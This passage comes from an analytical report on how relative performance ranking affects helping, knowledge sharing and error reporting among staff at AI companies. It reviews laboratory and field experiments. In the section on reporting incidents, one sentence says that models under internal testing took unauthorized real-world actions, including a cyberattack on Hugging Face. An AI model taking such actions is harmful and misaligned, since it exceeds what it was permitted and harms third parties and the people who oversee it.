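Suppose that one unit of output adds $50,000 to a company's value and that Ana owns 0.01 percent of the company. If she helps a colleague produce one more unit, her stake gains $5. That nearly covers the $7 cost of strengthening one rival in a pool of 150, but it is far below the $250 cost in a pool of 5. To offset that, she would need to own 0.5 percent of the company, and few employees of a large company own that much. If Meta's roughly 72,000 employees owned the whole company equally, each would hold about 0.0014 percent and gain about 70 cents from a colleague's extra unit.

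Shares matter more when the help is very valuable. An engineer who owned 0.0014 percent of the company would gain about $139 if their advice saved it $10 million. This is more than the rank cost of lifting one rival by one unit in a pool of 10. But people often don't know beforehand which request for help will be worth $10 million.

A team bonus is usually a stronger incentive than company shares because fewer people divide it. In the model by Dutcher and colleagues, every member is paid for each unit the team produces, and the apparent top performer also receives a bonus. Without the top performer's bonus, members help each other. As that bonus grows, they work harder but help less, and eventually they sabotage each other. The extra effort and the lost help cancel out exactly, so the bonus doesn't change the team's total output. This exact result depends on the equations they chose, but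 it shows how an employer could pay for a bonus, see people work harder, and still get no more output. Danilov, Irlenbusch and Harbring (2019), in *Helping under a Combination of Team and Tournament Incentives*, also studied how a team bonus can encourage help among people competing for rank. Both groups tested their predictions in laboratory experiments.

### Unequal colleagues

The pool-size formula assumes that all rivals are alike, but they rarely are. In the team of ten, two people get the top rating. Chloe has 88 points, just behind Ben's 91 and far ahead of Jon's 68. If she gives Ben a unit of help, she could miss the top rating, whereas giving Jon the same help would barely affect her chances.

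The costs to Chloe of raising each colleague's output by one unit still add up to what she gains from one more unit of her own, because raising everyone's output equally leaves the ranks unchanged, whatever their abilities. If that gain is $1,000, helping Ben produce one more unit might cost her $700, helping Ana do so $200, and helping the other seven people produce one more unit each $100 in total. In a pool of 150, the average cost would be about $7, but helping Ben could still cost hundreds of dollars if he and Chloe were close rivals for the last top rating. Large pools therefore protect cooperation less when people know who their nearest rivals are.

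*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economic literature, found that the strongest contestants are usually the main targets of sabotage because they are the greatest threat. The pattern can reverse when all but one person wins a prize, because people then try to avoid finishing last and gain most by harming the weakest. A quota for the lowest rating creates this kind of contest. Jon risks little by helping Ana but could lose the job by helping the engineer who scored 70.

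If one contestant is far ahead, neither ranking nor help matters much. In Lazear and Rosen's equation, the gain from another unit shrinks as the lead grows, because luck is less likely to change the result. Ana could help Jon, or even Chloe, with little risk if certain of the top rating. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by the economist Matthias Kräkel in which a contestant deliberately helps a rival to make the contest less equal, so that both can work less hard afterwards.

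### Colleagues who work together for years

People who expect to need help later have a reason to give it now. Suppose Ana and Ben regularly help each other, and each favor reduces the helper's output by 0.2 units and raises the other person's by one unit. Once each has helped the other, both have gained 0.8 units. If the company pays $1,000 per unit, each is $800 better off. Individual credit can therefore encourage helping between colleagues who trust each other, although it discourages a single unreturned favor.

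If Ana and Ben compete only against each other, trading help leaves their ranks and their chances of promotion unchanged. Either could get ahead by accepting help and not returning it. In Drago and Garvey's model, a bigger promotion prize therefore reduces how much help two workers can sustain, however long they expect to work together.

In a larger pool, the result is different. If the pool has ten people, Ana and Ben both move ahead of the other eight, so each gains about $711 from the exchange ($800 from their own extra output, minus $89 because of the other's). But if all ten help each other equally, nobody moves ahead and the gain from rank disappears. Ranking in a larger pool may therefore encourage small groups of allies who share useful knowledge with each other and keep it from everyone else.

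Drago and Garvey compared their theory with a 1988 survey of 839 employees at 23 Australian workplaces, most of them in manufacturing. The survey asked how often colleagues refused to let others use their equipment, tools or machinery. Refusals were more common in groups where the researchers estimated that promotion brought larger rewards. In groups with longer service, the estimated chance that colleagues "never" refused fell from 51.5 percent to 47.3 percent when the expected reward rose from about $30 to $63 a week.

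Lending a tool usually takes little time, so rivalry explains the result more easily than lost time does. But the researchers had to infer the promotion prizes from pay that schooling, occupation, job tenure and similar factors could not explain, some of which may have been unrelated to promotion. The evidence on individual credit is less consistent. In the working paper, piece rates were associated with more helping in groups with longer service. In the published version, *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, Drago and Garvey (1998) concluded that piece rates and profit-sharing had little effect. The finding about promotion appears in both versions.

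### Managers who give credit for help

Helping a colleague can improve the helper's rank if the manager notices. In the two-worker model, strengthening a rival doesn't hurt the helper's rank once the helper gets half the credit, because both then gain equally.

A helper needs much less credit to break even in a larger pool. In a pool of ten, suppose Ana helps Ben produce one more unit of work and the manager credits Ana with a tenth of it. Ana gains $100 from the credit but loses $100 from Ben's remaining nine-tenths of a unit, at $111 a unit, and so breaks even. In general, the helper needs 1/N of the credit, or less than 1 percent in a pool of 150. This share only makes up for the money the helper loses by having a stronger rival. If Ana gave up a full unit of work to help Ben gain one, Ana would need all the credit to break even.

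Managers can learn from peer feedback who helped, but the people who write it may be competing with the helper. Ben might leave out Ana's help to keep the credit. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment in which people who judged their competitors' work underreported it. Feedback from someone outside the comparison pool would avoid this conflict of interest.

Employees can also compete for credit for helping. Drago and Garvey cite William Whyte's 1956 study of General Electric's management trainees, in which Whyte concluded that the winners had to cooperate with the others, but "co-operate better than they do." An engineer competing this way would rather give a presentation to the whole department, which the manager can see, than spend an hour out of the manager's sight finding the fault in someone's code.

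### Rivals outside the pool

Helping someone does not lower an employee's rank if the two are not competitors. An engineer who tests models, for example, loses only time by helping a product team in another comparison pool. Companies that rank teams in separate pools therefore protect cooperation between teams, but each pool is smaller, so helping a close colleague hurts the helper's own rank more.

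Outside candidates also reduce the cost of helping colleagues. Suppose Ana competes for a promotion against nine colleagues and several applicants from other companies. If the applicants' performance accounts for half of the threat to Ana's chances, then raising all nine colleagues' performance by one unit costs her $500 instead of $1,000. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe the same effect on sabotage in a model by the economist Kong-Pin Chen. An employee can sabotage only colleagues but must also outperform the outside candidates, so working harder becomes more attractive than sabotage.

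## What experiments and company records show about sharing and helping

Laboratory experiments mostly support the second premise, that relative ranking reduces helping and sharing among colleagues. In the most direct experiment, people under a forced distribution sent their teammates about a third fewer useful messages than people whose supervisor could pay everyone equally. Evidence from real workplaces also supports the premise, but it is scarce because companies rarely record who helped whom.

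### Sharing facts under a forced distribution

*Forced distribution rating systems and team collaboration* (Loberg, Nüesch and Foege, 2021) reports three experiments with volunteers from a large German university. Each experiment had 20 groups of one supervisor and three employees. In each of ten rounds, the employees did a task and the supervisor divided a bonus pool among them. Some supervisors could divide the money as they liked, while the others had to give two thirds to one employee, a third to another and nothing to the last.

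In the experiment on sharing, the three employees had to estimate numbers, such as the population of Brazil in 2016. All of them knew that Germany had 83 million people. One also knew that Germany had 36 million more people than Spain, another that Egypt had 49 million more than Spain, and the third that Brazil had 112 million more than Egypt. They could work out the answer, 208 million, only by combining what they knew. They had ten minutes and could talk in a chatroom that the supervisor couldn't read.

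Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are the three employees and the pool is €60. If they all share their facts, each answers 208 million, but a supervisor under the forced distribution must still pay one of them €40, another €20 and the third nothing. Each gets €20 on average. If Chloe reads the other two facts and withholds her own, only she knows the answer, and she will probably get the €40. When supervisors could choose the bonuses, 70 percent of those they paid were exactly €20, so Chloe would have much less to gain by withholding her fact.

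The table gives the average results of all three experiments. In the other two, the employees sorted playing cards into sequences, alone or as a team.

| Task | Measure | Supervisor free to choose | Forced distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cards alone | Seconds needed | 313.9 | 273.9 |
| Sorting cards as a team | Seconds needed | 395.2 | 471.6 |
| Estimating numbers | Error in the estimate | 8.1% | 20.6% |
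| Estimating numbers | Words each person wrote per round | 62.9 | 40.5 |
| Estimating numbers | Statements relevant to the task | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Estimating numbers | Informal statements | 2.5 | 1.8 |

Under the forced distribution, employees made 37 percent fewer statements relevant to the task, and their estimates were two and a half times as far from the truth. The difference in relevant statements is too large to attribute to chance, even if each group counts as a single observation. Employees also made 28 percent fewer informal statements, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, so Loberg and colleagues concluded that employees held back useful knowledge in particular. This conclusion is less certain, because 20 groups are too few to tell whether the difference in informal statements was chance. Employees may have talked less about everything.

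Lost time can't explain much of this result, because typing one fact takes a few seconds and the employees had ten minutes.

Resentment might explain it, though. On a five-point scale, employees rated the fairness of their bonuses at 4.04 when the supervisor could choose and 3.22 under the forced distribution. Under the forced distribution, a supervisor who saw three correct answers had to leave one person with nothing, and people treated like that may stop contributing without considering whether they gain by it. If resentment is the main reason, a ranking that staff accept as accurate would do less harm than an arbitrary one.

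In the card-sorting experiments, the effect of a forced distribution depended on whether employees worked alone or together. Employees who each sorted their own pile finished 13 percent faster under it. *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, by Berger, Harbring and Sliwka, also reports a productivity gain among people working individually. But when three employees sorted the piles together, they took 19 percent longer. The supervisor was in the room and could watch them, and the experimenter saw no sabotage. But the supervisor had no measure of what each person had contributed, so the ranking must have been partly guesswork. The employees may have helped each other less or just made less effort. Only the chatroom experiment measured sharing directly.

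Several features of these experiments probably made the effect larger than it would be in a company. A third of the employees received no bonus, while Meta expects to give none to about 3 percent of its staff. The top bonus was also twice the middle one, compared with about 1.7 times at Meta. Loberg and colleagues expect smaller gaps to weaken both the gain in solo work and the loss in teamwork. The employees' bonus pool also stayed at €60 however wrong the group's estimates were, and only the supervisor lost money. An employee who owns company shares has at least a small reason to care whether the others succeed.

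The groups of three are less of a problem than they seem, because every chatroom message reached all of the writer's rivals. In a larger pool, helping one rival does less harm to the helper's own ranking, but sharing with everyone does just as much. The experiment is therefore a reasonable model of an engineer deciding whether to post a finding to the whole department, but a poorer model of one deciding whether to answer a colleague's private question.

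An older experiment by Ferrin and Dirks (2003), which Loberg and colleagues describe, found a similar pattern in pairs. People paid for the pair's joint performance shared more and trusted each other more than people paid for outperforming their partner did. Because the experiment compared competition with a team bonus, it doesn't show how much of the difference came from ranking and how much from the lack of a shared reward.

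### Ranks without a prize

To separate the effect of ranking from that of individual credit, an experiment has to add ranks and change nothing else. Chambers and Baker (2020) came close to this in *Robust Systems of Cooperation in the Presence of Rankings*. They put 592 students, lecturers and staff of an American university into 74 groups and repeatedly asked them whether to give points to other participants. Once giving had become routine, some groups began to see performance ranks. Participants lost the points they gave away both before and after this change, so any difference between these groups and the others must come from the ranks rather than individual credit.

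Seeing their ranks reduced people's odds of giving to 0.36 times the odds in groups that received no information, according to Bocconi University's summary, *How employees' rankings disrupt cooperation and how managers can restore it* (2020). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, if people who received no information gave 80 percent of the time, their odds of giving would be 4 to 1. The odds for people who saw their ranks would then be 1.44 to 1, so they would give about 59 percent of the time.

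Neither the abstract nor the university's summary mentions any prize for a high rank. People may have cared about their rank for its own sake, or they may have learned from it that they had given more than they got back. The summary mentions both concern about losing rank and a sense of unfairness. Either way, a company that keeps its rankings but cuts the bonuses attached to them might still have the problem.

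Giving fell most in the groups that had been most generous. According to the summary, this suggests that rankings do particular harm in cooperative cultures. Some of the pattern may be arithmetic, because a group that gives 90 percent of the time has further to fall than one that gives 30 percent.

Some groups saw each person's past giving as well as the ranks. After a brief disruption, they returned almost to their earlier level of giving. Over the whole period, their odds of giving were 1.87 times those of groups that saw ranks alone. In the example, that would raise giving from 59 to about 73 percent. In most companies, colleagues and managers see only some of the help people give, so real workplaces probably fall between these two conditions.

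### Dismissing the bottom half

Dismissal raises the stakes more than a bonus does. *The hidden cost of firing your lowest performers* (Miller, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cardella, Kugler and Mao tested the effect of dismissal on 194 university students. The students had five minutes to copy as many book identification numbers as they could, and the experimenters ranked them by the result. In one group, only the top half continued to the second stage. In another, the experimenters removed half at random. In a third, everybody continued.

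Students who faced removal for a low rank completed about 21.5 percent more entries than those who were sure to continue, with equal accuracy. Those who survived the cut then played several games for money. In one, they decided how much of $12 to share with a partner. In others, they could pay into a common fund, send a partner money that the experimenters tripled, or take a partner's money to increase their own. Compared with the better-performing half of the group in which everybody continued, the survivors shared less, paid less into the fund, sent and returned less money, and took more.

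Both groups had competed for the same bonus in the first stage, so the experiment shows what the threat of dismissal adds to existing competition. It doesn't compare ranking with no ranking. It is closer to General Electric's old rule than to Google's ratings, though GE removed a tenth of its staff rather than half. The students who survived a random cut behaved more like those who had never been at risk, so competing for survival seems to matter more than watching others leave.

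The survivors were less generous than others in the games, even though no rank was at stake and the economic model therefore predicts no difference. They may have carried a competitive attitude into the games. If so, a yearly ranking could affect behavior between reviews as well as just before them, but the games can't show whether such an attitude lasts for months.

The threat of removal may also have changed who survived. If competitive people respond most strongly to it, more of them will finish in the top half, and the survivors will be less generous even if nobody's character has changed. A company would be left with less cooperative staff whether the threat changed people or selected them. The samples were also small, with only about 32 survivors of the ranked cut if the three groups were equal in size.

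### Sabotage

*Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* found that forced grades, which had raised output, lowered it once workers had a simple way to sabotage each other. A company therefore can't rely on the gain of 6 to 12 percent unless it is confident that its staff can't or won't damage each other's work.

*Sabotaging competitors, both real and illusory* (Engel and Simon, 2025) found that sabotage in a laboratory has other causes besides ranking. Engel and Simon recruited 560 people, most of them students, to count ones and zeros in tables for about €5. Nearly all worked at the same time as an anonymous partner. In half of the pairs, the partners could also sabotage each other. Each member of these pairs received an extra €1 to keep or spend on lengthening the partner's recorded time. Spending 10 cents added 10 percent to that time. The competition varied in intensity.

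| Competition | People who chose sabotage | Average share of the €1 spent |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus, partner's time never revealed | 23% | 7.3% |
| No bonus, both times revealed at the end | 32% | 5.7% |
| €2.50 for the faster partner | 56% | 23.1% |
| €2.50 for the faster partner, whose tables might be easier | 61% | 22.6% |

The only clear jump came with the bonus. The other differences between neighboring rows could be due to chance. The last row includes only people whose own tables were the standard size. In the third condition, 57.5 percent of those who chose sabotage won the €2.50, compared with 41 percent of those who didn't.

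In the first row, participants had nothing to win and would never learn how their partner had done, yet almost a quarter of them paid to harm the partner. Engel and Simon repeated this condition with 56 new participants, who first had to pass a quiz on the rules, and 27 percent chose sabotage. Some of them may have feared that the partner would sabotage them first, or enjoyed doing harm. The 56 percent sabotage rate under competition therefore can't all be attributed to competition. The contest for a bonus accounts for roughly 32 percentage points of it.

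The experiment also made sabotage unusually easy. It was anonymous and within the rules, and it cost at most €1, yet 44 percent of the people competing for the bonus refused. An engineer who corrupts a colleague's dataset risks dismissal, but one who leaves a useful fact out of a conversation risks almost nothing, because nobody can tell whether the omission was deliberate. Ranking is therefore more likely to reduce sharing at an AI developer than to cause sabotage.

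### Testimony and records from workplaces

Critics of performance ranking most often cite Microsoft's old stack ranking system, and much of what the public knows about its effects comes from testimony. Former employees told Kurt Eichenwald, for a 2012 *Vanity Fair* article on the company's decline, that strong engineers avoided working with one another for fear of a lower rank. One admitted to withholding just enough information from colleagues to stay ahead of them.

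This is believable, partly because the engineer who withheld information was confessing rather than accusing someone else. It also fits the theory, since two excellent engineers on one team compete for the same top rating. But people with a grievance are more willing to talk to a journalist, and Eichenwald was looking for reasons why Microsoft had fallen behind. The accounts show that some engineers behaved this way, but not how many did or whether the same people would have been generous under another system.

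The end of Microsoft's curve in November 2013 would be a poor natural experiment because the company also reorganized its divisions that July and replaced Steve Ballmer with Satya Nadella as chief executive the following February. If engineers shared more code in 2015 than in 2012, the new rating system would be only one of several possible reasons.

Few studies measure helping in real workplaces. In Drago and Garvey's survey of Australian employees, when the promotion prize was about twice as large, the estimated chance that colleagues never refused to lend their tools was four percentage points lower. This effect is much weaker than the 37 percent fall in useful messages in the chatroom experiment. The two numbers measure different things, and the survey compared larger prizes with smaller ones, not ranking with no ranking. Even so, the gap is a reason not to assume that effects found in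 the laboratory are as large at work, where people who have shared a workshop for years have more reasons to help each other than strangers in an experiment do.

Pull and Glökler (2020) conducted a German field study of forced distributions and cooperation, and advised companies that these systems "might reduce the cooperativeness of employees." Loberg and colleagues also cite a study of multinational companies by Fey and Furu (2008), which found more knowledge sharing between units where incentive pay was based on the whole company's results. This supports the idea that a shared reward encourages helping, but companies that value sharing may also be more likely to choose such pay.

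The economist Iwan Barankay ran a three-year randomized trial among furniture salespeople, some of whom stopped receiving information about their rank. That group's sales rose by 11 percent, according to his paper *Rank Incentives* (2012). Only men changed their performance. The effect was larger where salespeople had more freedom to shift effort between furniture brands, because those who ranked worse than they expected moved their effort elsewhere.

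The trial measured sales, so it isn't evidence that ranking reduces helping. But the salespeople sold more without the ranks, which weakens the case for accepting some loss of cooperation in return for harder work. The switching between brands suggests that a disappointing rank can lead people to spend their time on different tasks, which might increase or reduce helping. An engineer ranked low for writing code could turn to helping others instead, or could stop helping to try to raise the rank.

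Company records can also show who leaves. At the multinational firm in Bond's *Cut to the Curve*, employees were at least 34 percent more likely to quit if the forced curve had given them a lower rating than their managers thought they deserved. When such employees leave, their colleagues can no longer go to them for help, even if everyone who remains is as helpful as before. None of the experiments measured this loss, because their participants couldn't resign and take years of knowledge with them.

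Schools provide evidence on high-stakes competition that lasts for years. In *Class Peers as Competitors and Educators*, Rosenzweig and Xu (2026) used a nationally representative survey of American high school students and records of where refugee students were placed. Their model predicts that when more able classmates arrive, students make less effort and become less willing to help, especially where academic recognition depends on rank. In competitive schools, high-performing students spent less time on homework when stronger students joined their year, and no longer benefited from learning alongside them. This result is consistent with students refusing to help each other, though they may also have become discouraged and stopped asking for help. The equivalent in an AI company would be a team that hires an outstanding engineer and learns little from them.

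### When competition encourages helping

Ranking can make people more cooperative when it rewards them for contributing to their group. In an experiment reported in *Rank-Based Incentives in Team Production* (Ono, Ohtake and Hanaki, 2026), participants decided how much to contribute to their group, and those who ranked higher for contributing earned a better return on their contributions. The ranking significantly increased contributions, although they didn't rise in proportion to the strength of the incentive.

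The result fits the theory, because participants won by benefiting the group. Premise 2 is therefore too broad. Ranking people by their own output discourages helping, but a ranking based on how much they help could encourage it. Such a ranking would be harder to produce in a company than in an experiment, because a manager sees only part of the help that engineers give each other, whereas a computer can record each participant's contribution exactly.

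Competition between teams could also increase cooperation within them. If ten engineers share a prize for outperforming another team, each gains when a teammate improves. They then compete with the other team instead of each other. A group that tests models for dangerous behavior might hesitate to lend its best tool to a competing group, even if its own members help each other.

Sharing can fail even without competition. In their review of earlier research, Loberg and colleagues note that employees often don't have time to pass on what they know, or don't realize that it would be useful to anyone. An engineer who has found a fault in a testing tool may never learn that another team uses the same tool. People also share without a bonus because they want a reputation as experts, expect favors in return, and enjoy being useful. If a company abolished ranking but set aside no time for sharing,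 its staff might share no more than before.

Complaints about ranking are hard to interpret because companies often tighten their rating systems when they are cutting jobs, as Meta did in 2025. Staff who become less helpful at such times may be responding to the ranking, to fear of losing their jobs, or to the extra work left by departing colleagues.

### From student volunteers to AI researchers

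Most of the experimental participants were students competing for a few euros or dollars, and students do not always behave as employees do. *Invoking Social Comparison to Improve Performance by Ranking Employees* compared the two and found that ranking improved the performance of both students and factory employees who were willing enough to take risks. But the two groups responded differently to public ranking and to pay based on rank.

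The financial professionals in *Monetary and social incentives in multi-tasking* (Stefan, Huber and colleagues, 2023) are the participants who most resemble AI researchers in pay and training. They divided their effort between a ranked task and an unranked prosocial task, which benefited others. Those who fell behind in the ranking worked harder overall but took effort away from the prosocial task. Those who were ahead relaxed and devoted a smaller share of their effort to the ranked task.

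If AI researchers behave the same way, an average would miss much of ranking's effect. Engineers who fear a low rating would help less, while those who feel safe would have time to help. That might limit the damage, since the strongest engineers often have the most useful help to give. But many people at an AI company were among the best wherever they worked or studied before, and under a forced distribution some of them learn for the first time that they rank behind their colleagues.

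The money matters less to some of these researchers than it did to the students. In the chatroom experiment, an employee received €55 in total for coming first and €35 for coming second, which is 36 percent less. At Meta, the $17,000 gap between "outstanding" and "excellent" is 17 percent of the half-year's income for someone who would otherwise earn $100,000 in those six months, but 1.7 percent for someone who would earn $1 million. Highly paid people may still care about the rating itself. Chambers and Baker's participants gave less once they saw their ranks, apparently with no prize attached. Standing also affects which researchers get computing power and who leads the next project.

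The kind of work AI researchers do is a stronger reason to expect the findings to carry over. They train and test models together, using shared code and data, and it is often unclear who deserves credit for a result. This is much more like sorting cards as a team, where forced distribution slowed people down, than like sorting them alone. Forced ratings may also increase effort less in such jobs. *Ranking Employees Hinders Creativity* (2022) reports that Cardinaels and Feichter found forced ratings unlikely to improve performance compared with unrestricted ones. Forced ratings raised stress, which made employees less creative, especially in work such as consulting that is hard to measure objectively. An AI company might therefore get little extra output to offset any loss of sharing.

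The effect could be stronger or weaker over longer periods. The experiments with Loberg's groups lasted about two hours, whereas employees work for months between reviews, with far more at stake in each one. Loberg and colleagues think this could strengthen both the good and the bad effects of a forced distribution. But researchers who will need each other's help next month have a reason to be generous that students in a two-hour experiment lack. AI research is also a small field, so an engineer known for hoarding results may struggle to find collaborators at the next company.

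These findings make it likely that a strict forced distribution reduces sharing in a small research group whose members compete mainly with each other, but they give no reliable estimate of how much. The evidence is weaker for companies that use loose targets across hundreds of people. Nobody can apply these findings to OpenAI or Anthropic without knowing whether they rank staff.

The loss would probably begin with information that nobody has asked for. In the chatroom, each employee had to volunteer a fact the others didn't know existed. Refusing a direct request looks unhelpful, and the colleague may complain to the manager, but an engineer who notices something odd in another team's data and says nothing will usually escape blame because the other team doesn't know that anything was withheld.

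## Reporting errors and incidents when colleagues are rivals

Relative ranking probably makes people more reluctant to admit their own mistakes, but it can also give them a reason to report a rival's. Premise 3, that ranking discourages people from reporting safety problems in the same way as it discourages helping, is therefore true of only some reports. There is little direct evidence. In the closest experiments, people either compete or have an error to report, but not both.

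In 2026, models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing internally took unauthorized actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both developers took steps to pause training while they investigated, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Staff may have to report an incident like this or a lesser problem, such as a badly run test that would have missed it. A report often reveals who made a mistake, and the consequences for the reporter depend on whose mistake it was.

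### Who gains and who loses

Suppose again that one unit of output is worth $1,000 to an engineer in a pool of ten, and that an engineer loses credit for one unit when the manager hears of a mistake they made.

| Where the flaw is | Who gains from a report | Who loses credit | Effect on the reporter's expected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reporter's own work | The company and nine rivals | The reporter | Falls by $1,000 |
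| A rival's work | The company, the reporter and eight other rivals | The rival | Rises by about $111 |
| A project the whole pool shares | The company | Everyone equally | No change |
| The work of a team in another pool | The company | The other team | No change |

Ranking can be harsher or more lenient than a fixed standard on people who admit mistakes. Suppose the manager of the ten engineers deducts five points for a mistake. If Ben admits one, his score falls from 91 to 86. He keeps his "exceeds" rating under the fixed standard, where the cutoff is 85, but under the split he falls behind Chloe and loses the top rating. If Chloe admits one instead, her score falls from 88 to 83, so she loses "exceeds" under the fixed standard but stays in the middle under the split. An engineer with 70 points would drop to 65 and still get "meets" under the fixed standard, but would replace Jon at the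 bottom of the ranking.

Under ranking, how much an engineer loses by admitting a mistake depends on whether colleagues admit theirs. If all ten engineers admitted a five-point mistake, nobody's rank would change. Ben loses his top rating only because Chloe hasn't admitted a similar mistake. She may not have made one, or she may have hidden it.

An employee gains most from reporting a rival's mistake when the two are closely ranked. The average gain is $111, but Chloe could take Ben's top rating if their manager learned of his mistake. She gains nothing by telling Ben privately, because he could then fix it before anyone noticed. Ranking therefore discourages private warnings and encourages complaints to the manager. The company may learn more from a complaint, since a private correction leaves no record for other teams, but Ben may be less willing to show Chloe his work afterwards.

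A flaw in a shared project doesn't change anyone's rank if it lowers every score equally, but the manager may associate the first person to report it with the delay. If only one engineer has noticed the flaw and found a way around it, that engineer also has a reason to keep quiet, because the flaw could lower rivals' scores but not their own. The corrupted dataset that Ana could warn her rivals about is an example.

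Ranking matters least when the flaw is in another team's work, because the person reporting it usually loses only time. Even if both teams belong to one pool of 150, the reporter would gain only about $7 by taking a unit of credit from someone on the other team.

### Admitting one's own mistake

People hide many of their mistakes even when nobody ranks them. In *The Honesty Penalty*, Sloof, Tait and van de Ven (2026) put 264 people into teams of one manager and two workers. The workers did sums and a color-naming task against the clock, learned privately whether they had made a mistake, and decided whether to tell the team. The manager then chose between two projects. The ambitious one paid each person €10 or €20 if it succeeded and €2 if it failed, and it always failed if either worker had made a mistake. The safe one always paid €4. The manager could then deduct up to €2 in total from the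 workers' pay.

Workers hid 34 percent of their mistakes, although this cost everyone money. Each person earned €2.17 on average when the team's mistakes stayed hidden, compared with €3.88 when someone admitted one. But workers who had made a mistake lost less if they let their teammate confess. Managers deducted an average of €0.54 from a worker who was the only one to admit a mistake, but just €0.09 from a worker who had made one and stayed silent while the teammate confessed.

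In a second experiment with 144 people, managers could deduct up to €12, and workers hid 43 percent of their mistakes. Across the two experiments, hiding rose from roughly 30 percent of mistakes at the start to 45 percent by the last round. Working together for longer didn't reduce hiding. In the first experiment, workers who stayed in the same team for ten rounds hid 36 percent of their mistakes, and those who changed teams every round hid 32 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

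The deductions were too small to explain so much hiding. In the first experiment, admitting a mistake increased a worker's deduction by €0.18 on average but could raise the worker's pay by €2. Sloof and colleagues suggest workers also wanted to look capable. If so, ranking could make people hide more mistakes even when no bonus depends on it, because a low rank makes a person look less capable.

The workers weren't competing, but the results give a rough idea of how large a prize for rank would make hiding mistakes profitable. A worker who admits a mistake gains €2 unless the teammate admits one too, which happened about a third of the time. The average gain is therefore about €1.33, or €1.15 after the extra deduction. If the worker with fewer known mistakes won a prize, with ties settled by lot, admitting a mistake would reduce a worker's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, whatever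 the teammate did. A prize of €2.30 would therefore cancel the average gain from admitting a mistake, and a larger one would make hiding it more profitable.

Managers may not realize how much they discourage honesty. Sloof and colleagues asked 243 people to imagine managing a mechanic. These participants awarded average bonuses of $674 to $874 after an admitted mistake, compared with about $400 after a breakdown the mechanic hadn't explained. In the laboratory, however, 49 percent of managers punished a worker who admitted a mistake more heavily than workers who left a failure unexplained. Another 35 percent punished most heavily when a project failed and both workers had stayed silent, and the rest never punished anyone.

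### Lying to win

Hiding a mistake resembles overstating one's results, which researchers have studied in competitions. Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014), in *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, paid people for the performance they reported, without checking it. People lied more in a winner-take-all tournament than when they earned a fixed amount for each unit they reported. When they could choose between the two schemes, the less honest chose the tournament more often, so a company that rewards top performers far more than others may also attract people who are more willing to exaggerate. *Honesty in tournaments* (Conrads, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2014) found that people in two-player contests were more honest when the gap between the prizes was small.

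Much of this effect may come from the money at stake rather than from competition itself. In *Lying in competitive environments*, Dato, Feess and Nieken (2024) compared a contest with individual pay, keeping the expected gain from lying the same in both. Participants privately saw a high or low lottery outcome and reported it. In the contest, the person who reported the higher outcome won, while under individual pay a random draw replaced the opponent's report. In the contest, 57.4 percent reported a high outcome, compared with 53.9 percent under individual pay, a difference that could be due to chance.

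A third version had no competitor, but a bystander lost money whenever the participant won. In this version, 49.6 percent reported a high outcome, significantly fewer than in the contest. Dato and colleagues conclude that the desire to win increases lying. Reluctance to take money from someone else may partly offset this effect, although their evidence was weak. They also expect the desire to win to be stronger in real work, where winning reflects a person's ability more than it does in a lottery.

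Rotterdam School of Management reports that people lie less when a fixed bonus pool is divided by relative performance than under profit sharing, because a lie could take money from a colleague, which they consider unfair. Ben might likewise admit his mistake if he realized that hiding it would keep Chloe from getting the top rating.

The largest test found that competition made people behave slightly less morally. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) reports 45 experiments, each designed by a different research team to compare moral behavior with and without competition, with 18,123 participants in total. The average effect was about 0.09 standard deviations. If behavior follows a bell curve, the average competitor would behave less morally than about 53 percent of people who weren't competing, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect.

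The results also varied widely with the experiment's design. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the variation that Huber and colleagues estimated implies that competition would improve behavior in roughly three out of ten such experiments. The evidence of harm came mainly from the half of the experiments that other researchers had rated lower for quality. A single tournament experiment is therefore weak evidence about what would happen at an AI developer.

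These experiments may understate how often rivals hide errors, because participants had to state something false. An engineer can often hide a mistake by saying nothing, which is easier to excuse.

### Reporting a rival's mistake

Competitors are willing to lie about each other as well as about themselves. In *Unethical Behavior and Group Identity in Contests* (Benistant and Villeval, 2019), 192 people competed in pairs at decoding letters. The computer then drew a number from −5 to 5 for each person, representing luck, to be added to their score. In some rounds participants entered their own number, and in others their opponent's. A higher score improved the chance of winning a prize twice as large as the loser's.

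When participants could gain by lying, they raised their own number 27.5 percent of the time and lowered their opponent's 27.4 percent of the time. These figures are for pairs with no group identity, but belonging to the same group as the opponent made no difference. Most lies were as large as possible. In another version, where the experimenters couldn't detect lies, participants inflated their own results more than they reduced their opponents'.

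False reports would make it harder for managers to act on true ones. Suppose one test in ten has a serious fault, and a rival reports every such fault but also falsely reports faults in 27 percent of the sound tests. Only about 29 percent of the reports would then be true, and a manager who had seen many of them might start ignoring them. Few engineers would go this far, because a colleague can rerun a test and expose the lie. Exaggerating a real but harmless fault is safer.

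People at work are also reluctant to get a colleague into trouble. In *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010) asked 198 auditors at a large accounting firm in Germany to imagine finding an error in a client's accounts shortly before publication. Both the client and the head of the auditors' office wanted as few corrections as possible. Some participants imagined that they had made the error themselves, and others that a colleague at the same level had made it. Some imagined working in an office that was open about mistakes and treated them as a chance to learn, and others in one that blamed people for mistakes and expected them to get it right the first time.

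| Average willingness to report, out of 10 | Open office | Blaming office |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's own error | 8.65 | 8.80 |
| A colleague's error | 8.91 | 7.86 |

Blame made auditors less willing to report a colleague but didn't change their willingness to report themselves. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that harsh evaluation makes people hide their own mistakes and expose other people's. Gold and colleagues had expected auditors to be more willing to report themselves than to report a colleague, partly because people dislike informers.

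The experiment doesn't settle the question for ranked engineers. The auditors weren't competing with Meyer for a rating, so they had nothing to gain from exposing him. They also described what they would do in an imaginary case, where honesty carries no risk, and about a third gave the highest possible answer. Chloe has a much stronger reason to report Ben, although she might dislike doing so just as much.

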